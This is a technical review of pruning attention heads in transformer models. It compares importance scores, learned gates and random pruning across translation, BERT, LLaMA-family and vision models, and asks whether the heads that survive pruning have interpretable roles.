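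Pruning could remove about 20 percent of the heads in the translation model and 40 percent in BERT, about 58 heads in each, with no visible loss of performance. Performance fell sharply after that. The limit also depended on the task. BERT could lose up to 60 percent of its heads when classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and 50 percent when recognising paraphrases or judging whether sentences are grammatical. In the translation model, removing more than 60 percent of the encoder–decoder heads ruined the output, but BLEU stayed around 30 with only 20 percent of the heads left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention. Pruning half of BERT's heads made it modestly faster. It processed 17.5 percent more examples per second in batches of 16 or more, and 1.9 percent more when handling one example at a time.

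Michel and colleagues got better results from ranking heads by gradient than by masking, which is odd because the gradient only estimates what masking measures directly. Noise is the likely reason, since most single-head effects on BLEU were too small to distinguish from zero, which made their order largely random. Hao and colleagues also found masking much worse. They scored heads by accuracy on 200 examples, where the smallest possible change is half a percentage point, so many heads must tie. The gradient score can detect much smaller differences.

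Differences in importance between heads develop during training. Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller German–English model at various stages of training. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), its performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if all heads mattered equally. From the tenth epoch on, the model kept 85 to 90 percent of its BLEU score after losing up to 40 percent of its heads.

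A ranking can also go out of date as pruning proceeds. In the example of two heads that back each other up, removing the first changes the second head's slope from 0 to −1. *Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) therefore recomputes the scores after every removal. Its score multiplies the sizes of the gradients for a head's query, key and value matrices. With about a fifth of its heads left, BERT still classified the sentiment of financial texts with 90.1 percent accuracy, down from 96.8. Accuracy collapsed quickly when heads were pruned in the reverse order, so the ranking is informative. Guo and Sheridan compared their method with random pruning and with a fixed ranking by how spread out each head's attention is, but not with their own score computed only once, so it's unclear how much the recomputing helped.

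Deleting whole heads may be too crude for current models. Sheth and colleagues found that performance dropped steeply once they had wrongly removed a few important heads. They therefore used the masking scores to protect individual weights, multiplying each weight's size by a factor from 1 to 10 according to its head's score and then deleting the weights with the smallest products. With 20 percent of its weights removed this way, Llama-3-8B scored 70.8 percent on a set of science questions. It scored 43.9 percent when pruned with Wanda, a standard method that ranks weights by their size and the strength of their inputs. On the GSM8K maths problems, the model did better with Wanda, scoring 72.1 percent against 65.4. But it scored only 59.5 percent on GSM8K when Wanda removed just 10 percent of the weights, so some of these gaps may be noise.

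### Finding critical heads from random groups

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* looks for the few heads that a particular ability depends on, whereas the methods so far look for heads a model can do without. It removes heads in random groups, never individually, records the accuracy for each group, and works out which heads' removal best explains the low scores.

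The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much for any one task. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B normally solves 78 percent of a set of maths problems, but its accuracy drops to about 50 percent in a few of the runs with heads removed. If one head is missing from all of those runs and present in the others, it is probably responsible. If hundreds of heads each contributed a little, every run would lose about the same amount of accuracy, and no head would stand out.

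The second assumption is that the damage from several heads roughly adds up. For run $i$, the model of the accuracy $y_i$ is

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{N} \Phi_{ij}\,x_j + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ is missing from the run and 0 otherwise, $x_j$ is the effect of removing that head, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with nothing removed, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers noise and interactions between heads. There are far more unknowns than runs, so ordinary regression has no unique answer. The study uses the Lasso, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_j |x_j|$. The penalty pushes most of the estimated effects to exactly zero. The heads with the most negative effects are the candidates.

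In theory, the number of runs needed to find $k$ important heads among $N$ grows in proportion to $k\log(N/k)$, much more slowly than $N$. For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the study used 100 runs on 100 GSM8K problems. Each run removed a group of about 20 heads, with the groups balanced so that each head was removed in about two runs.

The study tested six models on maths (GSM8K), short programming problems (MBPP), swearing and rhyming. The table gives the average drop after removing the top five heads, in percentage points for every task except swearing, where it is the percentage fall in the number of swear words.

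| Model | Heads | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 40.8 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 22.8 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1,920 | 23.3 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 784 | 60.5 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 512 | 31.7 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 |

Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by at most 3.7 points. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its maths score by about 6 points, so the chosen heads matter more than most. The study concludes that abilities are more localised in larger models, but the table barely supports this. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less in maths than the 7-billion one, and the smallest Llama model lost more in swearing than the middle one. The swearing results also come from only 12 prompts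 and varied widely between repeats.

Compressed sensing takes far fewer runs than masking every head, but only if the search for good settings is not counted. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, a greedy search tried every remaining head, removed the one whose loss did the most damage, and repeated this five times. It took 5,120 runs, and removing the heads it found lowered the maths score by 55.4 points. Masking each head once took 1,024 runs, and removing the top five lowered the score by 47.9 points. Compressed sensing achieved a drop of 48.4 points with 100 runs. To find good settings, however, the study recommends trying 100, 200 and 300 runs with three group sizes each, which adds up to 1,800 runs, more than masking every head once.

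The exact list of heads is also unreliable. With 100 runs, the method recovered on average only a third of the top five heads identified by masking one head at a time, and with 300 runs about half. Two heads, head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15 (counting from zero), account for most of the loss in maths, about 35 points. The other three heads in the top five may matter little.

The study's method sometimes returned "universal" heads, which affect many tasks at once. The researchers excluded these before measuring specificity, which partly explains the small effect on general benchmarks. Removing one such head from the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's average score by 81.3 points in maths and 37.9 points on the general benchmarks, and the model often repeated a single sentence. Another universal head, in the first layer, gives nearly all its attention to the start token.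 Sok and colleagues' score would make it an early candidate for pruning, but they protect the first layer from pruning.

Treating the effects of heads as additive works less well when removing many heads. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) removed random sets of heads from groups of three layers in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on history questions. They fitted decision trees, which can represent combinations of heads, and used them to choose which heads to keep. The pruned models were more accurate than those chosen with an additive Lasso. Interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the effect in the later layers. For finding five maths heads, the compressed-sensing study got about the same result with 300 runs as ProxySPEX did with 500, a 41-point drop against 42. But those 500 runs were a tenth of the number Butler and colleagues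 used, and the problem is much easier when two heads account for most of the effect.

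## How does a model learn which heads to keep, and what do the kept heads do?

An importance score ranks the heads of a model that has already been trained. Voita and colleagues instead selected heads through further training. They gave each head a gate, added a penalty for each open gate, and trained the gates together with the model's weights until most gates had closed. Then they examined what the remaining heads attended to. Their translation models have six layers of eight heads for each of the three kinds of attention (encoder, decoder and encoder–decoder), or 144 heads in all.

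### A penalty on open gates

Each gate is a single number that multiplies its head's output and is the same for every sentence. Ideally, training would minimise the translation loss plus a constant $\lambda$ times the number of nonzero gates. It would then keep a head only if removing it would raise the translation loss by more than $\lambda$.

Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of open gates. Moving a gate from 0.5 to 0.4 doesn't affect that number, so the slope is zero. The number changes only when a gate reaches exactly 0, where it jumps. Penalising the size of the gates would provide a slope, but the model could then shrink a gate from 1 to 0.01 and make the head's output weights 100 times larger, which lowers the penalty without removing the head.

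Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, got around this by making the gates random. Training adjusts a location parameter, $\log\alpha$, which controls how likely the gate is to be open, and draws a new value for the gate in each batch. The draw follows what they call the Hard Concrete distribution:

$$u \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1), \qquad s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right)$$

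$$\bar s = s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma, \qquad g = \min(1, \max(0, \bar s))$$

$\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly $s$ clusters near 0 and 1. The usual constants are $\beta = 2/3$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$, so the second line stretches $s$ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Without the stretch, a gate could come close to 0 but never reach it, so no head would be fully off.

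When the location parameter is 0, a $u$ of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.5. A $u$ of 0.1 gives an $s$ of about 0.04 and a stretched value of about −0.06, so the gate is exactly 0. A $u$ of 0.9 gives a gate of exactly 1.

A gate is open whenever $\bar s$ is above 0, which with these constants means that $s$ is above 1/12. Solving for $u$ gives the probability:

$$P(g \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right) \approx \sigma(\log\alpha + 1.6)$$

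This is about 0.83 for a location parameter of 0 and 0.08 for −4. "Open" includes gates that are only partly open:

| Location parameter | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 91.7% | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 16.8% | 66.4% | 16.8% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 7.9% | 91.7% |

Voita and colleagues replaced the count of open gates with the sum of these probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

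The sum changes smoothly with every location parameter, so it has a gradient everywhere. The translation loss also has a gradient with respect to the location parameter, except in batches where the draw lands exactly on 0 or 1. Almost every gate ended up nearly always closed or nearly always fully open, although the penalty doesn't reward a gate for being fully open. Voita and colleagues attribute this to the random draws, which make intermediate values unreliable. Because so few gates varied much between draws, they could set each gate to 0 or 1 at test time and run an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

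Learned gates can also handle two heads that back each other up, a case that gradient scores and single-head masking miss. Suppose that removing either head alone leaves the loss unchanged, removing both raises it by 1, and the penalty $\lambda$ for each kept head is 0.2. The loss and penalties then add up to 0.4 for keeping both heads, 0.2 for keeping one, and 1 for keeping neither. At first the penalty lowers both gates' chances of being open. Once random draws start closing both gates at the same time, the loss rises, and a small difference between the two determines which head stays. The method should end up keeping exactly one head, but which one may depend on chance during training.

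### How few heads translation needs

Voita and colleagues first put gates only on the encoder's 48 heads. They started from a fully trained English–Russian model, retrained the encoder's weights together with the gates, and kept the decoder's weights fixed. Otherwise, the decoder might learn to do what the pruned encoder heads did, and the remaining heads would no longer show what the encoder has to do. Even with the decoder fixed, the encoder's other heads or feed-forward layers could still learn to do what the pruned heads did.

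With only ten of its 48 encoder heads, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model on WMT, a standard collection of parallel texts. On film and television subtitles, it stayed within 0.25 BLEU with four heads. Because the encoder has six layers, keeping four heads leaves at least two layers with no attention, and those layers process each position separately.

Michel and colleagues' translation model lost about 6 BLEU when they cut its encoder to a fifth of its heads without retraining. The languages and models differ, but retraining probably accounts for much of the gap. If so, ten heads are enough for a retrained encoder, though the other 38 may still have contributed to the original.

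Next, Voita and colleagues put gates on all three kinds of attention. They also trained models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models.

| Text | Heads left (encoder / decoder / encoder–decoder) | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 / 48 / 48 | – | 29.6 |
| WMT | 14 / 31 / 30 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| WMT | 12 / 21 / 25 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
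| WMT | 5 / 9 / 12 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles | 48 / 48 / 48 | – | 32.4 |
| Subtitles | 27 / 31 / 46 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| Subtitles | 6 / 9 / 13 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

The models trained from scratch did worse in every comparison, by up to 0.5 BLEU. Extra heads seem to help during training even when the finished model doesn't need them. But the differences are small, and the scores have no error bars.

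In these experiments, pruning removed encoder heads first and encoder–decoder heads last, which makes sense because the decoder has no other access to the source sentence. Decoder self-attention mattered almost as much as encoder–decoder attention on WMT, where sentences average 24 tokens, but less on subtitles, where they average 8. Within the decoder, the surviving self-attention heads were mostly in the lower layers and the surviving encoder–decoder heads mostly in the upper ones.

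### Three roles

Before pruning any heads, Voita and colleagues looked for the roles they play. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the model's top-scoring word back through the network and divides the credit for it among the heads. In each layer, a few heads received far more credit than the rest. They inspected the attention patterns of those heads, noticed three kinds of behaviour, and defined a criterion for each.

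Positional heads favour one relative position at least 90 percent of the time. For each of these heads, that position was either the previous or the next token. Their largest attention weight averaged more than 0.8.

For the syntactic heads, which have to beat a fixed-offset rule by at least 10 percent, an automatic parser supplied the grammatical relations. The accuracies below are for the best head in each English–Russian model, with the rule's accuracy after the slash:

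| From → to | WMT | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| Subject → verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| Verb → object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| Object → verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Noun → adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adjective → noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Verb → adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
| Adverb → verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

Some heads clearly track subjects and objects, but the evidence for adjectives and adverbs is weak. For adverbs, it depends on whether the 10 percent threshold is relative or in percentage points. The best WMT head for finding an adverb's verb beat the rule by 6 percentage points, a relative improvement of 13 percent.

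The best head for finding a verb's subject did much better on subtitles than on WMT. Voita and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this is because verbs in subtitles have to agree with more varied subjects. About 91 percent of WMT subjects are in the third person, compared with 47 percent in subtitles. They also found several heads tracking the same relation, so these roles are not exclusive to one head.

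The third role is attending to rare words. A single head in the first layer did this in every model, whether the target language was Russian, German or French. In subtitle sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most frequent, the head pointed to that token 66 percent of the time and to one of the two rarest 83 percent. In the WMT models, it pointed to one of the two rarest in more than half of such sentences. Unlike the positional heads, it spread its attention widely, yet relevance propagation ranked it well above every other head in its layer.

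None of these roles is strictly semantic. Rare words tend to carry more of a sentence's content, but the test would also count a rare spelling. Voita and colleagues didn't test for semantic relations, such as the one between a pronoun and its referent, so their results don't show that semantic heads were absent.

### When roles move to other heads

With 17 encoder heads left, about a third of the original number, the subtitle model still had heads for every role Voita and colleagues had identified. They conclude that these roles are the most important for translation.

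As pruning continued, some roles moved to other heads. For example, positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well, so one surviving head could meet the criteria for several roles. Roles that move like this aren't stable and therefore aren't separable, and a label such as "previous-token head" may be right for the full model but incomplete for the pruned one.

The experiment can't show why the roles moved. A positional head might have had some ability to track verbs and objects from the beginning, or it might have gained it while the encoder was retrained. Distinguishing these explanations requires keeping the weights fixed, as a later method called causal head gating does.

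Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, applied the same gates to a model that summarises news articles. They could prune 34 of 64 heads with little effect. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, fell from 38.76 to 38.67. Every head that attended to neighbouring tokens survived, and these made up almost half of the remaining heads.

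The head closest to a semantic role in that model focused on place names. The gates removed it, although it looked important for summarising news. An identical model trained from a different random starting point had no such head. Before pruning, removing any single head made no significant difference to ROUGE-1, except for one head that the designers had trained to copy words from the article. After pruning, removing any one of six heads made a significant difference, and most of those six were positional. In a variant with sparser attention, one of the remaining heads attended almost exclusively to the word "the", which is a reason to doubt that every remaining head has a meaningful role.

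### Fixing the number of heads

The penalty controls the number of surviving heads only indirectly. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, tried Voita and colleagues' method on BERT and found the number of heads hard to control. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number from 30 to 11, and some increases in $\lambda$ left more heads. However small they made $\lambda$, at most 117 of the 144 heads survived.

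Their own method fixes the number of heads, $K$, in advance. Each head has a learned weight $w_h$. During training, the method adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each weight and selects the $K$ highest totals, so that lower-ranked heads sometimes get a turn. Selecting the top $K$ is another jump with no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with $K$ rounds of softmax. If $r_h^{(1)}$ is the weight plus noise and $\tau$ is a temperature, the rounds are

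$$g_h^{(k)} = \mathrm{softmax}_h\!\left(\frac{r_h^{(k)}}{\tau}\right), \qquad r_h^{(k+1)} = r_h^{(k)} + \log\!\left(1-g_h^{(k)}\right), \qquad g_h = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_h^{(k)}$$

When a head receives nearly all the weight in one round, the method adds a large negative number to its total, which keeps it out of later rounds. The weights in each round sum to 1, so over $K$ rounds the gates sum to $K$. Lowering the temperature during training pushes each gate towards 0 or 1. When Li and colleagues kept 12 of BERT's heads, the selection stopped changing after 14,000 training steps, and the rest of the training adapted the model's parameters to the selected heads.

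When Li and colleagues pruned BERT to 12 heads, its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by 5.5 points. A German–English translation model lost 4.22 BLEU when they cut it from 72 heads to four. They trained the weights and gates of these models together. They also trained gates with the weights fixed, which allows a fairer comparison with Michel and colleagues' gradient ranking. With 24 heads left, BERT was more than 70 percent accurate with learned gates and less than 50 percent with the gradient ranking. The translation model scored above 20 BLEU with learned gates and about 0 with the ranking. Learning which heads to keep therefore helps even without retraining the weights, and retraining them helps further.

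The results were closer against Voita and colleagues' method, which performed about as well until fewer than a sixth of the heads remained. Li and colleagues couldn't get the exact numbers of heads they wanted to compare by adjusting $\lambda$, so they added back or removed heads according to their gate values. This may have put the older method at a disadvantage.

In BERT, most of the remaining heads were in layers 3 to 7, and pruning removed the heads in the top three layers first. In the translation model, no encoder self-attention heads remained once the total fell below 16. Positional and syntactic heads in the encoder are therefore not strictly necessary in this smaller model, although translation is worse without them.

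Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, argue that learned gates are unstable and need careful tuning. They group heads with similar attention patterns, keep the head with the highest gradient score from each group, then retrain the model once. Their method automatically sets the number of groups at the point where more groups would add little variety. On MultiNLI and a film-review task, it outperformed the methods they compared it with, especially when few heads remained.

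They also object that gate-based methods typically judge heads in isolation. This is not quite fair, because whether a gate closes depends on which other gates are open during training. Their own method compares only attention patterns, so it can treat two heads as duplicates if they attend to the same words but extract different information.

### Learned gates in frozen language models

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, trained gates for existing language models while keeping the models' weights fixed. They used a straight-through estimator, which sets each gate to exactly 0 or 1 when running the model but computes gradients as if the gate were a smooth sigmoid. Their objective penalises open gates, and penalises the model's loss only if it exceeds the full model's.

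Keeping only 471 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads lowered perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 10.08 to 9.16. Keeping 471 heads chosen at random raised it to 146.82. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the gates on other WikiText passages, so part of the improvement may come from adapting the model to that kind of text. When they instead trained the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the gates kept a different set of 642 heads.

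They were mainly interested in passages the models had memorised from the training data. When they prompted GPT-2 XL with 16 tokens, pruning cut the number of passages it reproduced word for word from 5,590 to 315. They also used entropy to measure how widely each head spreads its attention, with 0 meaning that all the attention is on one token. On memorised text, average entropy per head rose from 1.27 in the full model to 3.53 in the pruned one.

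Removing heads with concentrated attention may explain part of this rise. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro argue that it can't, because their objective didn't use entropy, but the gates could have removed such heads for other reasons. Sok and colleagues, for instance, found that heads focused on the start token are often dispensable. Removing heads also changed how the remaining ones attend, without any retraining. All 1,200 heads had a total entropy of 1,528 before pruning, and the 471 survivors had 1,664 afterwards. Entropy can't be negative, so the survivors' total must have risen by at least 9 percent, though the change may be much smaller than the averages suggest.

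Pruning for a narrow task can leave heads that are easier to label. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses sentences like those of Li and Janson, in which Mary gives something to John and the model has to predict his name. Most of the surviving heads in layers 14 and 15 attended to the correct name, and several of them directly raised its score. Others attended to the repeated name, "Mary", and lowered its score. These roles are more closely related to meaning than attending to the previous word is. But the correct name is always the one that appears only once, so a head could find it without representing who gave what to whom.

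### Pruning an image model

In *Pruning as a Lens*, Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026) combined learned selection with a new way of sorting heads by role. They studied the small (72-head) and base (144-head) versions of DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens.

To show what a head does, they draw a Laplace map. The method treats the patches of an image as points in a network and the attention between them as the strength of the links. It averages the two directions, so a link between patches $m$ and $n$ has one strength, $A_{mn}$. It then looks for ways of assigning a number $x_m$ to each patch that keep this sum small:

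$$x^{\top} L x = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{m,n} A_{mn}(x_m - x_n)^2$$

$L$ is the network's Laplacian matrix, which has each patch's total link strength on the diagonal and subtracts the individual links. The sum is small when strongly linked patches get similar numbers. Giving every patch the same number makes the sum zero but doesn't distinguish the patches, so the method uses the next three solutions (the eigenvectors with the second to fourth smallest eigenvalues) as the red, green and blue of a picture. Patches with similar colours tend to be closely linked by attention.

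The maps suggested three types of head:

- Convolutional heads produce horizontal or vertical stripes, as if they filtered the image along one direction. There are 6 in the small model and 9 in the base model, all in early layers.
- Router heads produce an almost uniform picture with a few isolated spots. In each colour channel, at least 96 percent of the patches must be within 0.1 of the most common value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and this must hold for at least 75 percent of 50,000 test images. The small model has 11 and the base model 17.
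- Semantic heads separate objects from the background or pick out their parts.

The semantic type has no numerical criterion like the one for routers. A map that follows the outline of an ostrich shows that the head groups the ostrich's patches, which it could do by colour or texture without recognising a bird. So "semantic" is a looser label here than for a head that links a pronoun to its referent.

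The name "router" is also a hypothesis. Książek and colleagues suggest that the isolated patches are hubs that collect and pass on information, but the formula suggests that they are patches with weak links to the rest. If one patch gets a very different number from all the others, the sum is roughly the total strength of that patch's links, so weak links give the smallest values. A test of the information at these patches gave mixed results. In the base model, a simple classifier recognised the image's subject from a router patch 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 47.7 percent for an ordinary patch from the same map. In the small model, the figures were 37.7 percent for a router patch and 41.2 percent for an ordinary one.

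Their pruning method, SAPER, learns a score $r_i$ for each head and converts the scores into gates that add up to a chosen number $k$:

$$g_i = \mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\frac{r_i - b}{|\alpha|}\right), \qquad \sum_i g_i = k$$

$\mathrm{Lap}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the Laplace distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The threshold $b$ is set so that the gates add up to $k$, and $\alpha$ is a temperature. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and $k = 1$, a temperature of size 1 gives gates of about 0.65, 0.26 and 0.10. At size 0.1, the gates are about 0.997, 0.003 and 0. Książek and colleagues lowered the temperature during training, then removed all but the top $k$ heads and trained the rest of the network further. They kept the heads' weights fixed in nearly all experiments because changing them usually made the results worse.

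The table gives the base model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, after pruning and distillation (training the pruned model to imitate the full one). The baselines keep random heads, keep the heads with the largest activations, or learn an ordinary sigmoid gate for each head.

| Heads kept (of 144) | Random | Largest activations | Sigmoid gates | SAPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
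| 6 | 62.5 | 68.2 | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| 12 | 68.3 | 71.2 | 78.5 | 75.5 |
| 24 | 72.7 | 74.9 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| 48 | 77.4 | 78.9 | 81.7 | 82.1 |

The full model reaches 84.1 percent accuracy. SAPER clearly beats choosing heads at random or by size, but sigmoid gates do better than SAPER with 12 heads and about as well with other numbers of heads. The advantage seems to come more from learning which heads to keep than from the exact method. Retraining the rest of the network also accounts for much of the accuracy, since the model was still 62 percent accurate with six random heads.

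Książek and colleagues repeated each experiment with three random seeds. When they kept 24 heads and trained on image labels, all three runs had 18 or 19 heads in common in the small model (the paper gives both figures) and 20 in the base model. Random selection would give an overlap of about 2.7 and 0.7 heads, respectively. With distillation, the three runs shared 14 heads in the small model and only 2 or 4 in the base model. Yet the distilled base models were more accurate than those trained on labels (80.6 percent compared with 74.8), and their accuracy varied little between seeds. Quite different sets of heads can therefore give about the same accuracy, as one would expect if many heads can replace each other.

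All three types were among the heads that SAPER kept most often, though it kept no convolutional heads in the small model when only 6 or 12 heads remained. Most kept heads had similar Laplace maps before and after pruning. The median overlap was 0.73 in the small model and 0.59 in the base model, where 1 means no change. The maps changed somewhat even though the heads' weights stayed the same, because the layers around them had changed.

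With so few heads left, removing a single one can greatly reduce accuracy. In one 12-head version of the base model, removing head 5 in layer 8 (counting from zero) lowered accuracy by 53.6 points, and removing head 6 in layer 11 lowered it by 31.3. Before such removals, 12-head versions were 64 to 75 percent accurate on average, depending on how Książek and colleagues trained them. They cite both drops as evidence that router heads are important, but their appendix lists the layer-8 head separately from the routers. The drops are also weak evidence about the full model, because the rest of the pruned network had been trained to work with just these 12 heads.

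## Does surviving pruning show that a head has a meaningful role?

The heads that survive pruning often seem to have recognisable roles. In Voita and colleagues' translation models, for example, they attended to neighbouring words, grammatical relations or rare words. But their survival doesn't necessarily mean that the model needs those particular heads, because it may only need a certain number of heads. A head can also be useful for something that its attention pattern doesn't show.

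### Pruning heads at random

If the surviving heads are special, a model that keeps randomly chosen heads instead should perform much worse. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, tested this on translation models with 144 heads. They removed heads at random, trained the rest of the model for another 30 epochs, and averaged the results over three random selections.

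| Heads removed | English–Russian BLEU | English–German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.09 | 27.95 |
| 50% | 29.38 | 28.02 |
| 60% | 28.94 | 27.88 |
| 75% | 28.22 | 27.49 |
| 87% | 27.47 | 26.92 |

In the last row, one head remains in each layer. Removing half of BERT's heads at random and then training for ten epochs lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points on average across four tasks.

Retraining probably explains much of this. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by importance but didn't retrain, and they could remove only about 20 percent of the heads from their translation model before its performance suffered.

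Careful selection does seem to help when few heads remain. When Voita and colleagues used learned gates to prune their English–Russian model to 26 heads, it lost 0.7 BLEU. Budhraja and colleagues' model lost 1.85 when they kept the same split of heads between the three kinds of attention but chose the heads at random. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their models differently.

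Budhraja and colleagues also tested whether findings about important heads help in deciding what to prune. Earlier work had suggested that self-attention matters most in the lower layers and encoder–decoder attention in the upper ones, so they compared models that kept more heads in those layers with models that kept more in the opposite layers. Favouring the "important" layers gave better translations at three of five pruning levels and worse ones at the other two. The differences were between 0.13 and 0.40 BLEU, and varying the random choice of heads alone produced a standard deviation of about 0.2.

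They concluded that interpreting heads does little to guide pruning, but they tested only the location of heads. They never compared keeping a head that tracks a verb's object with keeping another head from the same layer, so a head's individual role might still be a good reason to keep it.

The location of heads mattered somewhat in BERT. Removing every head in the six middle layers lowered accuracy on film reviews from 92.9 to 87.8 percent, while removing the heads in the top three and bottom three layers lowered it only to 92.3 percent.

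Budhraja and colleagues concluded that when heads are removed from BERT, the remaining heads compensate roughly equally. If a few heads had taken over the work of the missing ones, we might expect their weights to change most during retraining, but the researchers found no such heads. After they removed whole layers of heads, the average change in the remaining attention weights differed by less than 10 percent between any two layers. This is weak evidence, because a small change in weights can redirect a head's attention. BERT was also learning the task during retraining, which would have changed its weights even with no heads missing.

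### Survivors that differ between runs

Repeating the pruning is another way to test whether the surviving heads are special. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on nine language-understanding tasks, using five random seeds for each. The seeds set the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT, while the heads started with the same pretrained weights in every run. They then used Michel and colleagues' gradient score to prune heads and whole feed-forward layers, as long as the model kept at least 90 percent of its performance.

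Which heads survived depended heavily on the seed. Prasanna and colleagues measured agreement between the five runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across the tasks. If half of the heads survived in each run, for instance, two runs would agree about a given head 50 percent of the time by chance, and 58 to 66 percent of the time with a kappa in this range. Agreement was low because most heads had similarly low importance scores at any stage of pruning, so small differences between runs determined which ones were removed.

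Prasanna and colleagues next reset the surviving parts of BERT to their pretrained weights and fine-tuned them again. They did the same with random selections of equal size, which mostly performed as well as the surviving parts. Even "bad" selections, taken first from the parts that pruning had removed, scored 0.67 on average, about the same as older recurrent networks.

This is less surprising given that most of the selections contained over half of the model. If pruning keeps 60 percent of the heads, a random 60 percent includes, on average, 60 percent of the survivors. Even in a "bad" selection of that size, a third of the heads must be survivors, because pruning removed only 40 percent of all heads.

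Some heads survived with all five seeds, and these seem the likeliest to have meaningful roles. To test this, Prasanna and colleagues trained an image classifier to sort attention patterns into five types:

- diagonal, for attention to the previous or next word
- vertical, for attention to punctuation or special tokens
- a mixture of diagonal and vertical
- block, for even attention across a sentence
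- heterogeneous, for everything else.

They treated the number of heads with heterogeneous patterns as an upper bound on the number that might track non-trivial linguistic relations. The correlation between surviving every run and having a heterogeneous pattern was 0.015. They then multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, since a large weight on a very short vector adds little to the head's output. This raised the correlation only to 0.025. The classifier made mistakes (F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.74 on the two kinds of pattern, where 1 is perfect), but they are unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship.

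So Prasanna and colleagues could tell almost nothing from a head's survival about whether it had a potentially linguistic pattern. This is partly a matter of definition, because many of their important heads had diagonal patterns, which Voita and colleagues would count as a positional role. The two groups disagree less about which heads survive than about whether attending to the next word is a meaningful role.

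### Whether the other heads can adapt

Prasanna and colleagues also kept the model's weights fixed while choosing which heads to remove, whereas Voita and colleagues trained the weights and gates together. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* uses this distinction to reconcile Voita and colleagues' results with those of Kovaleva and colleagues, who disabled heads in BERT in 2019 while leaving the others unchanged. Kovaleva and colleagues found that, on most tasks, the most important head in each layer didn't tend to be interpretable. The same distinction may help to explain Prasanna and colleagues' results.

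Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta, \xi_h)$ be the training loss with weights $\theta$ and head $h$'s gate at $\xi_h$, and let $\theta^*$ be the best weights for the full model. There are then two ways to measure the damage from removing the head:

$$D_{\text{fixed}} = \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, 0) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, 1), \qquad D_{\text{adapted}} = \min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\theta, 0) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, 1)$$

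The second measure can't be larger than the first, because the minimum covers all possible weights, including $\theta^*$, but it can be much smaller. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector to every text and later layers depend on it. Masking the head might ruin the model's predictions, but with some retraining another component could supply the same vector, so the head would be dispensable by the second measure even though it is essential by the first.

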